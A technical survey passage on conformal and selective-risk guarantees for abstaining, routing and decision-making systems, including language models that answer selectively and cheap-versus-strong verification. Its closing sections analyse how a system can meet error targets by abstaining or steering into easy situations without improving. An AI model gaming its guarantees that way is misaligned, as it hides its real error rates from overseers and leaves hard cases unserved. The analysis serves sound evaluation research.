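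PEMI controls the false coverage rate only if it keeps just the orders that reproduce the entire sequence of decisions and if, given the decisions so far, later selections do not depend on whether the current set missed. Suppose a laboratory stops at its first miss, and every set it reports has a 10% chance of missing, so selection-conditional coverage is 90%. If the first miss comes at the nth selection, the share of misses is 1/n. The false coverage rate is the average of 1/n over many such laboratories, which is about 26%. Zheng and Jin leave control of the false coverage rate under arbitrary rules as an open problem.

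### The cases left out

CAP, EXPRESS and PEMI may calibrate on cases that the system rejected, as CAP does with compound B. They assume that every outcome becomes known by the next round, but a laboratory normally does not measure the compounds it rejects. OnlineSCI's threshold update needs outcomes only for selected cases.

None of these methods guarantees anything about rejected cases. In the first example, the 25 compounds with the lowest predictions are as strong as all the others, but the laboratory drops them because the model underestimates them. JOMI corrects the intervals for the 50 selected compounds but doesn't correct those 25 underestimates. Similarly, if a hospital selects patients for extra monitoring by their predicted risk, its prediction sets can have 95% coverage for the patients it monitors no matter how many high-risk patients it has wrongly sent home.

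## Guarantees for systems that abstain or route

A language model that sometimes replies "I don't know" selects which of its answers people see, so abstention can distort an error rate just as a laboratory's choice of compounds distorts coverage. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, answers 20 and gets 5 of those wrong. Its joint error rate, the probability that it answers and is wrong, is 5%. Its conditional error rate, or selective risk, is the probability that it is wrong given that it answers, which is 25%. The joint rate equals the conditional rate times the share of questions answered, or 25% × 20%.

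A 5% limit on the joint error rate therefore allows a quarter of the answers to be wrong if the system answers 20% of questions, and all of them if it answers 5%. A system that never answers has a joint error rate of zero and meets any limit. Its conditional error rate is undefined (0/0), so a guarantee on that rate does not constrain it. Methods that limit either rate therefore try to answer as many questions as the limit allows. A fixed loss for "I don't know", as in decision calibration, can also discourage abstaining.

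A company that pays compensation for every wrong answer can budget with the joint rate, but a user who has just received an answer needs the conditional rate.

### Limiting errors over all questions

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) controls the joint rate. The system generates a main answer and ten others to the same question, then asks the model how many of the ten agree with the main one. It gives the main answer if this count is at least λ, and otherwise abstains.

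The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. Raising λ can only turn answers into abstentions, so it never increases the loss. With n calibration questions, the method picks the smallest λ for which

(number of wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

For 999 calibration questions and α = 5%, this allows at most 49 wrong answers.

This works because, if λ were the smallest value that kept the average loss over the calibration questions and the new question at or below α, it would treat all n + 1 questions alike. For exchangeable data, the expected loss on the new question would then be at most α. The actual rule counts the new question as an error in advance, so its λ is at least as high, and a higher λ cannot increase the loss.

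The researchers tested the method with Google's Gemini Pro on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when somebody could have done something. The table below shows the averages for three confidence scores, with a 10% limit and 3,200 calibration questions. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Confidence score | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Abstentions | Wrong answers, share of answers |
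|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, each pair compared separately | 6.5% | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| Agreement, all answers compared at once | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Log-probability of the answer | 8.4% | 21.9% | 10.8% |

All three scores met the joint limit, but with log-probabilities, more than 10% of the answers were wrong. The true error rates may be higher than measured, because a language model judged whether each answer was right. The researchers checked 100 of its judgements by hand and calculated that the measured error rate could be up to 5 percentage points too low. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm that the true joint rate stayed below 10%.

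### Limiting errors among answers

The conditional rate is harder to control because it can rise or fall as the system answers more. If one of the four most confident answers is wrong, the rate is 25%. It falls to 10% if the next six are right, then rises to 18% if the eleventh is wrong. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) points out that the standard conformal method can fail arbitrarily badly for losses that can move in both directions.

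Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used a confidence bound instead. Their algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, takes an image classifier and finds a confidence threshold by binary search. At each threshold it counts the m calibration images that the classifier would label and the k labels that would be wrong. It then finds the error rate b that solves

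Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) bʲ(1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ′,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of m images. At this error rate, seeing k or fewer mistakes would have probability δ′, so the true rate is below b with confidence 1 − δ′. For 5 mistakes among 20 answers and δ′ = 5%, b is about 46%. If b is below the target, the search tries a lower confidence threshold, and otherwise a higher one. The total error allowance δ is split equally over the steps of the search.

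On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the underlying network was 93.5% accurate. With a target error rate of 1% at 99.9% confidence, the system labelled 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those labels wrong. With a 5% target, it labelled 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that binary search may miss an acceptable threshold when the error rate goes up and down as the threshold increases. The algorithm outputs the bound it reached, so a user can see when it has missed the target. A less visible problem is that the proof treats every tested threshold as fixed in advance, although the search picks each one based on earlier results on the same images. Dividing δ among all the thresholds the search could have reached would fix this and widen the bound only slightly.

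### Language models that answer selectively

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same binomial bound, usually called Clopper–Pearson, to language models. It accepts an answer if the model's uncertainty is below a threshold, and selects the largest threshold whose bound is within the target. The confidence level applies to each threshold separately, so searching many thresholds for the largest that passes makes it more likely that a bad one is selected by chance. Testing a fixed list of thresholds in order and stopping at the first failure avoids this.

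Confidence bounds leave a safety margin that makes the system abstain more often. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, tried to reduce it by controlling only the average over calibration sets. A conditional error rate of at most α is equivalent to

P(answers and is wrong) − α × P(answers) ≤ 0.

LEC therefore keeps a running total over the calibration questions, from the least to the most uncertain. Every wrong answer adds 1 − α and every right answer subtracts α. The threshold is the highest uncertainty at which the total is −1 or lower. At α = 20%, for example, 20 answers with 3 mistakes give 3 × 0.8 − 17 × 0.2 = −1, which just meets the condition.

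The published guarantee for LEC is false. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. Uncertainty scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and answers are right for scores below 0.1, wrong from 0.1 to 0.2, right from 0.2 to 0.6, and wrong above that. With 25 calibration questions and a 20% target, the exact conditional error rate is 20.8%. The threshold is fitted to the calibration questions, so it tends to land where their error rate happens to be low, whereas a new question has no influence on it. The extra +1 in the conformal rule corrects for this difference when the loss moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, but LEC's proof has no valid substitute for that correction.

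Other methods accept a small excess over the target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) searches a fixed list of thresholds and proves that the excess grows only logarithmically with the list's length. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) relies on large calibration sets. If the excess applies to the average over all questions, dividing it by the share answered gives the excess among answered questions, so one percentage point becomes ten for a system that answers a tenth of its questions.

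The repaired method, SC-LEC, starts from a cautious threshold tested on separate data. Suppose that at this threshold the system answers half of all questions and gets 10% of its answers wrong. With a 20% target, its margin is 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.05. SC-LEC may then extend the threshold past at most h more of the n calibration questions. A new question falls in this extension with probability at most h/(n + 1), and a wrong answer there reduces the margin by 1 − 0.20 = 0.8, so the extension reduces the margin by at most 0.8h/(n + 1) on average. For n = 1,000, keeping this reduction within 0.05 allows h to be at most 62, apart from a tiny correction for the chance that the starting threshold fails on the calibration data.

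The repair often costs many answers. These results are for a 20% target and two sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model:

| Questions | Model | LEC: answered | LEC: wrong answers | SC-LEC: answered | SC-LEC: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 32B | 99.96% | 16.0% | 77.5% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7B | 99.8% | 10.4% | 92.8% | 7.8% |
| TriviaQA | 32B | 63.8% | 20.2% | 39.0% | 10.4% |
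| TriviaQA | 7B | 34.7% | 19.9% | 0.4% | 12.2% |

The wrong-answer columns show what share of the answers were wrong. On these data, LEC never exceeded its target by more than about 0.2 percentage points, so the flaw in its guarantee did little harm. SC-LEC's guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets, and it also depends on a 95%-confidence test of the starting threshold.

Part of SC-LEC's gain comes from dilution. On CommonsenseQA with the 32B model, extending the threshold added about ten answers per 100 questions. Of these, 23.4% were wrong, but the overall error rate stayed within the 20% target because the answers below the starting threshold were more accurate.

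### Errors on each route

Instead of abstaining, many systems pass a question to a larger model, a more expensive check or a person. The system's error rate is then the average of the routes' error rates, weighted by the share of questions each route handles. If every route has an error rate of at most α, so does the system, but a limit on the system's error rate alone still allows a much higher error rate on a route that handles few questions.

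Suppose a company receives 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones. Each of its two models gets 2% of the easy questions wrong and 30% of the hard ones.

| Design | First model: wrong/answered | Second model: wrong/answered | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model answers everything | 76/1,000 (7.6%) | none | 7.6% |
| Hard questions go to the second model | 16/800 (2%) | 60/200 (30%) | 7.6% |

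Routing cuts the first model's error rate from 7.6% to 2%, but customers still receive the same 76 wrong answers. Under a guarantee that covers only the first model, this would count as a large improvement.

Wang, Ye and colleagues measured both rates by replaying CommonsenseQA questions through a pair of models. The 7B model kept 67.2% of the questions and got 8.0% of them wrong, and the other 32.8% went to the 32B model. The whole system's error rate was 16.1%, so about 33% of the answers on the second route were wrong. When each model answered nearly all the questions alone, the 7B model was wrong about 19.4% of the time and the 32B model 16.0%. Routing was therefore almost as accurate as using the larger model alone, with a third of the calls to it. But SC-LEC's guarantee covers only the questions that the 7B model kept.

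The routing version of LEC sets both models' thresholds together to control the error rate over all accepted answers, and it abstains if neither model is confident enough. That error rate is the right quantity for a user who doesn't know which model replied, but the proof uses the same correction as the single-model version, so it probably has the same gap.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses routing to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Cheap models judge first, and stronger ones take over when the cheap ones are unsure. On a subset of the Chatbot Arena data where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the system guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the pairs. If both figures were exactly 80%, people would agree with the system's verdict on 64% of all pairs, and it would give no verdict on another 20%.

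### When to trust a cheap check

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a system that decides whether to accept a language model's response. A weak verifier, such as another model, gives the response a score w between 0 and 1. A strong verifier, such as a person, can determine whether the response is right, but costs much more. The system can accept the response unchecked, reject it unchecked, or request the strong check and follow its result.

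The guarantee limits two error rates. The type-I rate is the share of wrong responses that the system accepts unchecked, and the type-II rate is the share of right responses that it rejects unchecked. Both condition on the strong verifier's verdict, even when the system doesn't request it, so they differ from the error rate among responses sent down a given route. Suppose the type-I limit is 15%. If 100 of 1,000 responses are wrong, the system may accept 15 of them unchecked. If it also accepts 600 right responses unchecked, 2.4% of the responses on the accept route are wrong. But if 900 of the 1,000 are wrong, it may accept 135 of them unchecked, and even if it also accepts all 100 right ones, 57% of the responses on that route are wrong.

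If the strong verifier is never wrong, the two limits apply to the whole system's mistakes, because mistakes then happen only on responses the verifier doesn't check. With both limits at 15%, the system accepts at most 15% of wrong responses and rejects at most 15% of right ones, so it makes mistakes on at most 15% of all responses. Sending every response to the strong verifier also meets both limits, but requires the most strong checks.

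If w is the true probability that a response is right, the cheapest policy uses two thresholds. It rejects low scores, accepts high scores and checks those in between. The algorithm, Selective Strong Verification (SSV), learns these thresholds without assuming that the scores are accurate:

1. If w is between the two thresholds, SSV always asks for a strong check.
2. If w is above the accept threshold or below the reject threshold, it usually acts unchecked, but asks for a strong check with a small probability q.
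3. When a check finds a wrong response, SSV raises the accept threshold by η(1 − α)/q if w was above it, and lowers it by ηα/q if not. In the middle region, q is 1.
4. When a check finds a right response, it adjusts the reject threshold in the mirror-image way, using the type-II limit β.

Dividing by q makes up for the unchecked responses. If SSV checks one in ten of the responses it would otherwise accept, each of those checks counts ten times. Without random checks, SSV could accept nearly every response, including many wrong ones, and never detect the errors.

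The theorem holds for any sequence of responses, including one that depends on earlier verdicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the type-I rate exceeds α by at most

(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq),

where N is the number of wrong responses and q is the smallest checking probability. The bound for the type-II rate has the same form, with N counting right responses. For η = 0.05, q = 10% and δ = 5%, the allowance is about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong responses, 10 points after 10,000 and 3 points after 100,000.

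Kiyani and colleagues tested SSV on small Sudoku puzzles, where it judged each proposed digit, and on mathematics problems. The error rates settled close to their targets. For Sudoku, both targets were 10%, and the final rates were 10.0% and 10.1%. But they used different step sizes and starting thresholds for different runs, so this accuracy may partly reflect tuning.

| Sudoku method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
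|---|---|---|
| Strong check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| SSV, both limits 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| SSV, both limits 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| SSV, both limits 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With 1% limits, SSV solved almost as many puzzles as checking every digit did, with 46% fewer strong checks. The savings were smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak scores separated right from wrong responses less clearly. SSV solved 60% of these problems using 2 strong checks per problem, while checking everything solved 63.5% using 2.8.

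SSV's decision depends only on the weak score, and its error rates are averages over all rounds. It can therefore accept many wrong responses to one type of problem and few to another. Kiyani and colleagues leave error control for each context to future work.

### Answers that nobody sees

When a system abstains, people often never learn whether the withheld answer was right. In the opening example, the system answered 20 of 100 questions, 15 of them correctly. If it had answered all 100, its accuracy could have been anywhere between 15% and 95%, and the 20 visible answers cannot narrow this range.

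Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat abstentions as missing data and ask how well a classifier would have done if it had not been allowed to abstain. An evaluator can estimate this from independent test data if the classifier has at least some fixed chance of answering every type of case. If it always abstains on certain cases, it could be arbitrarily bad at them and no one could tell. Choe and colleagues suggest that in safety-critical uses, a policy may have to require the classifier to answer a random selection of the cases on which it would otherwise abstain.

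A labelled calibration set avoids the problem at first, because the developer can check every answer in it, including those the system would withhold. But once the questions change, those checks give no information about withheld answers. Methods that learn during use have even less information. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) presents a method that controls the error rate among the answers given, even when an adversary picks the questions and the system sees only feedback on its own output, not the correct answer. OnlineSCI, the earlier method that learns only from reported cases, can stop reporting and then receive no feedback.

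A guarantee about the abstentions themselves, such as "at most 20% of the withheld answers were right", requires the system to record each answer it withholds and a reviewer to check a random sample of them. The sample cannot consist of cases that users complained about, or of answers that only just missed the threshold, because these may differ from the other withheld answers.

### How many abstentions to review

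Estimating the share of right answers among a large number of abstentions to within a margin m at 95% confidence takes about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m² reviews, where p is the true share. When p is unknown, p = 50% is the safe choice because it gives the largest number of reviews.

| Margin, in percentage points | Reviews if p is unknown | Reviews if p is near 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97 | 62 |
| 5 | 385 | 246 |
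| 2 | 2,401 | 1,537 |
| 1 | 9,604 | 6,147 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many reviews. Even with only 80 abstentions, as in the opening example, a margin of 5 points takes 67 reviews. Each group needs its own reviews, so a hospital that wants a margin of 5 points for each of ten reasons for abstaining needs up to 3,850 reviews.

Showing that a share is below a limit can take fewer reviews. If none of n sampled answers was right, the binomial bound used by Geifman and El-Yaniv simplifies to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, where b is the upper bound on the share and 1 − δ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, 59 reviews with no right answers show that fewer than 5% of the withheld answers were right, and 299 show that fewer than 1% were. An operator who plans to tolerate one right answer in the sample needs 93 reviews for the 5% limit, or 124 to tolerate two. The operator has to fix the sample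 size beforehand, because reviewing until the result looks good would invalidate the confidence level.

Reviews also take time to accumulate. If reviewers check a random 2% of abstentions, collecting 385 reviews takes about 19,250 abstentions, or about 24,000 questions for a system that abstains on 80% of them. If the system changes its threshold during that period, the earlier reviews cover a different set of withheld answers.

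## Coverage when the action changes the outcome

In the earlier examples, a growth was benign or malignant whatever the hospital did. But many outcomes depend on the action, such as a patient's recovery after a treatment or a customer's visit to a website after a marketing email. Statisticians describe these cases with a potential outcome Y(a) for each action a, which is what would happen if the system took that action. A patient has one potential outcome under surgery and another under monitoring, and the hospital sees only the one for the treatment it gives.

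Each action then needs its own prediction set C(x, a), which contains the likely outcomes of action a for a patient with features x. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) builds such sets with the guarantee P(Y(a) ∈ C(X, a)) ≥ 1 − α for each action. This guarantee averages over all patients, including those who would never get action a, while the action-conditional guarantee averages only over those who get it.

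### Choosing the most optimistic set

A coverage guarantee can hold for every action and still fail for the actions a system chooses. Suppose that each of five drugs would give all 1,000 patients a payoff of 6. The model overrates each drug for a different group of 100 patients, and its prediction set for them is 8 to 10. For the other 900, the drug's set is 5 to 7, which contains the true payoff, so every drug has 90% coverage.

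The max-min rule selects a worst payoff of 8 over one of 5, so the 500 patients for whom one drug is overrated all get that drug. Those 500 sets are all wrong, so coverage for the drugs that patients actually take is 50%, and it would be zero with ten drugs.

The problem also arises when the errors are independent across drugs. If each drug's set is too optimistic for a random 10% of patients, all five sets are right for only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of patients. Sets that are too pessimistic are mostly harmless to coverage, because the rule avoids a drug whose set is 0 to 2. Coverage for each drug alone counts both kinds of error the same way.

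Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. According to *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026), ordinary confidence intervals for the best-looking treatments typically cover the true value less often than stated. The effect also inflates estimates of average payoffs. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities in a world where no policy could beat random assignment. Standard methods, which use a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under other assignments, still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, 53 relied on such methods. Evaluating the policy with a second model, trained on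 separate data, does not solve the problem, because the two models can share biases.

One crude remedy is to raise the coverage of every set. If each of the five drugs has 98% coverage, at most 5 × 2% = 10% of patients have any wrong set, so coverage is at least 90% however the system chooses. But this also widens the sets for drugs that nobody would take, and the required coverage rises with the number of actions. With 100 actions, each set would need 99.9% coverage, which takes at least 999 calibration cases per action.

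### Policy-coupled coverage

Zheng and Jin, in their 2026 paper on counterfactual decisions, require coverage only where the system uses it. A policy π assigns an action to every set of features. If π is the policy that the max-min rule produces from the sets, policy-coupled coverage means

P(Y(π(X)) ∈ C(X, π(X))) ≥ 1 − α.

The sets in the five-drug example fail this condition at any target above 50%. The condition does not restrict the sets for actions the rule does not choose. A drug could have a set of 0 to 2 for every patient and a true payoff of 6, and its 0% coverage would not violate the condition because no one would take it.

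Zheng and Jin prove that this condition is enough to justify the max-min rule. If a hospital knows nothing about how outcomes arise except its prediction sets and the fact that they have policy-coupled coverage, no other policy can support a higher average promise in the worst case. The proof follows the single-outcome theorem by Kiyani and colleagues, except that each action's worst payoff comes from that action's own prediction set. As in that theorem, other policies can tie with the max-min rule.

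In a second theorem, Zheng and Jin show that the highest achievable average promise is the same under policy-coupled coverage as under a much stronger condition, which requires the same coverage under every possible policy. The proof starts from the best sets with policy-coupled coverage and enlarges the other actions' sets where their coverage is too low. Suppose the chosen drug's set has 92% coverage for patients with a certain profile. A second drug's set with 95% coverage can stay as it is, but a third drug's set with 60% coverage is replaced by the set of all outcomes. Coverage for this profile is then at least 92% under any policy. Enlarging a set never raises an action's worst payoff, so the max-min rule still selects the same drug with the same promise.

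Sets with policy-coupled coverage may still be unsafe to use with another policy, because the repair requires the true coverage of each set at each profile, which no one can learn from data without further assumptions. A doctor who overrides the recommended drug therefore has no guarantee for the alternative.

### Freezing the policy before calibration

Policy-coupled coverage has the same feedback loop between sets and actions as the action-conditional guarantee. Zheng and Jin's algorithm, Policy-Coupled Risk-Averse Conformal Prediction (PC-RACP), breaks the loop by settling the policy first. It uses logged data, which are records of past cases with their features, the action taken and the resulting outcome. It splits them into three parts:

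1. On the first part, it fits a model that predicts the outcome of each action.
2. On the second, it finds the price of coverage, β, that brings the model's predicted coverage up to the target. Choosing promises at this price, as in risk-averse calibration (RAC), fixes an action for every possible set of features.
3. From the third part, it keeps only the cases whose logged action matches the fixed policy's action. It weights each of them by one divided by the probability with which the old policy took that action.
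4. It finds the smallest β at which promises hold for a weighted share of at least 1 − α of these cases, counting the new case as a failure.
5. It gives the chosen action a set that contains every outcome whose payoff is at least the promise for the new β.

The second stage changes the promises but must not change the policy. If another action supports a higher promise at the new β, the algorithm assigns that higher promise to the original action. The original action's worst payoff then stays at least as high as any other's, so the max-min rule still chooses it. This avoids the mismatch between trial and final actions in the proof for AC-RAC, but it also means the calibration data cannot improve a poor policy.

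The weights correct for the old policy's habits. Suppose a shop emailed a random two thirds of its customers. Its new policy would email 300 of 900 customers in the calibration data and leave out the other 600. About 200 customers from each group match, so the matched cases are half emails, whereas the new policy sends emails to only a third:

| New policy's action | Customers | Matched | Failed promises among matched | Weight | Weighted cases | Weighted failures |
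|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 300 | 200 | 10 | 1.5 | 300 | 15 |
| No email | 600 | 200 | 40 | 3 | 600 | 120 |
| Total | 900 | 400 | 50 | | 900 | 135 |

Without weights, the failure rate would appear to be 50/400, or 12.5%. The weighted rate is 135/900, or 15%, the rate to expect under the new policy. This method is inverse-probability weighting, a standard way to evaluate one policy on data from another. It uses only outcomes that occurred, so a model's overly favorable predictions of unseen outcomes cannot make the new policy look better.

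The theorem guarantees policy-coupled coverage of at least 1 − α for any number of logged cases, as long as the cases are independent draws and the probabilities in the weights are correct. The guarantee holds no matter how bad the outcome model is, but a bad model leads to low promises.

### What the logged data must contain

The shop knows its email probabilities because it assigned the emails at random. Hospitals usually have to estimate how likely a doctor was to choose each treatment, and errors in these estimates cause errors in coverage. If the shop wrongly assumed a probability of one half for both actions, all the weights would be equal and it would get the misleading 12.5% again. Lei and Candès prove that their own intervals have approximately the right coverage if either the treatment probabilities or the outcome quantiles are estimated accurately. Zheng and Jin expect similar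 results for PC-RACP but do not prove them.

The features must also account for every reason for the old choices that is related to the outcome. If surgeons operated on patients who looked fit, and the records do not mention fitness, the logged results of surgery will be better than other patients can expect. Weighting by recorded features cannot correct this, and the logged data alone cannot reveal it.

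Finally, for each kind of case, the old policy must have had some chance of taking any action that the new policy takes. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) makes the stronger assumption that every action had at least some minimum probability in every case. A hospital that never operated on patients over 80 has no matched cases to learn from about surgery in that group.

Actions that the old policy rarely took are also a problem because they require many calibration cases. At a 95% target, a set can exclude outcomes only if the matched cases together weigh at least 19 times as much as the new case. The matched weights add up to about the number of calibration cases. If the old policy took the new case's action with probability 10%, the new case has weight 10, so about 190 calibration cases are needed. At 1%, the weight is 100 and about 1,900 are needed. Matches also become scarce when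 there are many actions. If the old policy chose at random among 100 actions, only about 1% of its cases match the new policy.

Several related methods also use logged data. In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022) use data collected under one policy to build intervals for the outcome under a given new policy, but they do not derive that policy from the intervals. PC-RACP's coverage is also an average over the data sets one might have collected. In *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, Wan, Li and Wu (2025) seek coverage for the particular data set in hand, again for a given policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a known safe policy and reweights past actions to find a new policy whose risk stays within a limit.

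In PC-RACP, each new case comes from the same population regardless of the policy's earlier actions, so the guarantee does not extend to actions that change later cases.

### Simulated decisions and marketing emails

Zheng and Jin first tested PC-RACP on simulated decisions with ten features, three actions and four possible outcomes. They ran the simulation 20 times with 30,000 cases each, using 30% of the cases to fit the model, 20% to learn the policy, 20% to calibrate and 30% to test. The tolerated error rate α ranged from 2% to 20%. To imitate real data, they estimated the logging probabilities even though they knew the true ones.

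The two baselines were RAC, which predicts a single outcome without considering the action, and a plug-in method, which modelled each action's outcome but did no calibration. PC-RACP's coverage stayed close to the target. RAC's fell slightly short because RAC learned from the mixture of outcomes under the old policy, which differs from the outcomes under its own choices. The plug-in method missed the target even though it fitted its model on 70% of the data. Its promises were also the lowest on average, and PC-RACP's were the highest.

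The second test used the Hillstrom data, from a randomised email campaign with 64,000 customers. A third got no email and two thirds got one, and the outcome was whether the customer visited the shop's website. The researchers chose these payoffs:

| Action | Payoff if no visit | Payoff if visit |
|---|---|---|
| No email | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Email | 0.10 | 0.90 |

PC-RACP's coverage was again close to the target for every α from 2% to 20%. RAC's coverage was consistently above the target, and its average promise was always lower than PC-RACP's. When α was small, both methods emailed very few customers. PC-RACP did better because it more often gave the customers it didn't email the set "no visit", with a promise of 0.40, instead of a set with both outcomes, which supports only 0.25. When α was larger, PC-RACP emailed many more customers than RAC did, and the set for those customers was almost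 always "visit", with a promise of 0.90.

These results measure promises, so a higher average promise doesn't show that customers visited more often or that the shop earned more. RAC's excess coverage also means that its lower promises held more often than required.

### One action can still fail

Policy-coupled coverage is an average over all the actions a policy takes, so reliable results from one action can hide failures from another. The email payoffs encourage this. Suppose every customer has a 20% chance of visiting after an email and a 10% chance without one. If nobody gets an email and every set is "no visit", promises fail for only 10% of customers. At α = 20%, half the error allowance is left over, and the highest average promise comes from spending it on emails. For 1,000 customers, the best policy is roughly this:

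| Action | Customers | Failed promises | Coverage | Average promise | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 143 | 114 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.260 |
| No email | 857 | 86 | 90% | 0.40 | 0.385 |
| Both | 1,000 | 200 | 80% | 0.47 | 0.367 |

The policy has exactly the required 80% coverage, but four out of five promises fail among the customers it emails. The emails raise the average promise from 0.40 to 0.47 and lower the average payoff from 0.385 to 0.367. Zheng and Jin report coverage only for all customers together, so their results do not show how often promises to emailed customers failed in the real campaign. Since the set for an emailed customer was almost always "visit", coverage for these customers was practically the share who visited.

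An action-conditional guarantee would require 80% coverage among the emailed customers and 80% among the others. Zhu and colleagues aim for this with AC-RAC, but only for outcomes that do not depend on the action. No published method appears to combine an action-conditional guarantee with one that holds when the action changes the outcome.

Freezing the policy solves part of the problem, because "customers the policy would email" then becomes a group defined by features alone, like an age band. The shop could calibrate each group separately on its matched cases, and the weighted argument behind PC-RACP would apply within each group. In a trial where everyone had the same chance of an email, the weights within a group would be equal, so the procedure would reduce to split conformal prediction for each group.

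However, the max-min rule may then reject the frozen policy. In the example, 80% coverage for emailed customers requires sets that contain both outcomes, which lowers the promise for an email to 0.10. Sending no email guarantees at least 0.25, so the rule would stop all emails. PC-RACP's way of preserving the policy does not help here, because it would require the promise for an email to be at least 0.25, which excludes "no visit" from the set and leaves coverage at 20%.

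A combined method therefore has to apply the separate targets while it learns the policy, perhaps with one multiplier for each action as in AC-RAC. It would have to estimate each action's coverage from weighted matched cases, then confirm that coverage on fresh data without changing the policy.

Zhu and colleagues also found that a free policy can guarantee more than any policy based on sets, and giving each action its own prediction set would not change this. In the earlier infection example, the specialised drug would still fall short of 95% coverage with separate sets, so everyone would again get the standard drug.

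The combined guarantee would also need far more data for rare actions. Suppose a new policy takes an action in 1% of cases, and the old policy took it in a tenth of those. Then only one logged case in 1,000 is a match for that action. At a 95% target, an informative set needs 19 matches, which takes about 19,000 calibration cases, compared with about 190 for policy-coupled coverage alone.

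## Whether conditioning on actions prevents steering into easy situations

Steering, such as referring difficult patients elsewhere, improves a system's record without making it better at difficult cases. Whether a guarantee discourages this depends on which rounds it groups together and what it requires of each group.

### The eight guarantees compared

| Guarantee | Conditioning event | Endogenous? | Data assumption | Promise |
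|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conformal controllers | The system takes a given action | Yes | Any sequence, if every action has a safe setting | Average loss for each action of at most ε, plus a constant divided by its number of uses |
| Threshold-calibrated coverage | The threshold falls in a given bucket | Yes | Any sequence with smooth scores | Coverage close to the target in each bucket |
| Decision calibration | The forecast leads to a given action | Yes | Independent cases from one population | Forecasts right on average for each action |
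| Sequential unbiased forecasts | The forecast leads to a given action, alone or combined with features | Yes | Any sequence | An average forecast error that shrinks as the event recurs |
| Action-conditional coverage | The max-min rule chooses a given action | Yes | Exchangeable cases whose outcomes don't depend on the action | Coverage of about 1 − α or more for each action |
| Selection-conditional coverage | The system selects the case | Yes | Exchangeable cases | Coverage of at least 1 − α among selected cases |
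| Selective risk | The system answers, or keeps a question on a given route | Yes | Independent questions | At most a share α of those answers wrong |
| Policy-coupled coverage | None, but only the chosen action's set counts | No | Independent logged cases with known action probabilities | Coverage of at least 1 − α over all actions together |

Some methods for selected cases and for routing also work on any sequence, with looser bounds. Guarantees marked "any sequence" in the table still hold when the system steers into easy situations, but they don't necessarily discourage it from doing so. The other guarantees assume that each new case comes from the same pool as the old ones, so they can fail if the system changes the pool.

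### Easy and hard situations

A system that makes errors in 1% of easy situations and 30% of hard ones has an overall error rate of 1% + 29% × h, where h is the share of all rounds that are hard. It meets a 5% target as long as h is below 4/29, or about 13.8%.

If 20% of rounds are hard, the average error rate is 6.8%. The system can lower it to 5% either by reducing its error rate in hard situations from 30% to 21%, or by entering hard situations in only 13.8% of rounds without learning anything.

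The table shows three ways in which a system with these error rates could meet the target over 1,000 rounds.

| Case | Action | Easy rounds | Hard rounds | Expected errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | common | 900 | 0 | 9 | 1% |
| A | rare | 0 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| B | first | 450 | 50 | 19.5 | 3.9% |
| B | second | 450 | 50 | 19.5 | 3.9% |
| C | first | 500 | 0 | 5 | 1% |
| C | second | 500 | 0 | 5 | 1% |

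In Case A, the error rate is 3.9% overall but 30% for the rare action. Action-conditional coverage would rule this out. Policy-coupled coverage would not, because it averages over both actions. Threshold-calibrated coverage would rule it out only if the rare action had its own thresholds. Separate controllers give the right kind of guarantee, but with the earlier constant of 50, their bound allows a 55% error rate after 100 uses. An auditor counting errors over those 100 uses would find 30, where the target allows 5.

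In Case B, both actions pass with a 3.9% error rate because each mixes hard rounds with nine times as many easy ones. Events that combine the action with the situation would separate the hard rounds from the easy ones and show a 30% error rate in each action's 50 hard rounds. The forecasting method of Noarov and colleagues allows such events.

In Case C, the system never enters a hard situation, and it passes every test. Conditioning on both the action and the situation doesn't help, because "first action in a hard situation" occurs in no rounds, and any limit on errors holds trivially for such an event.

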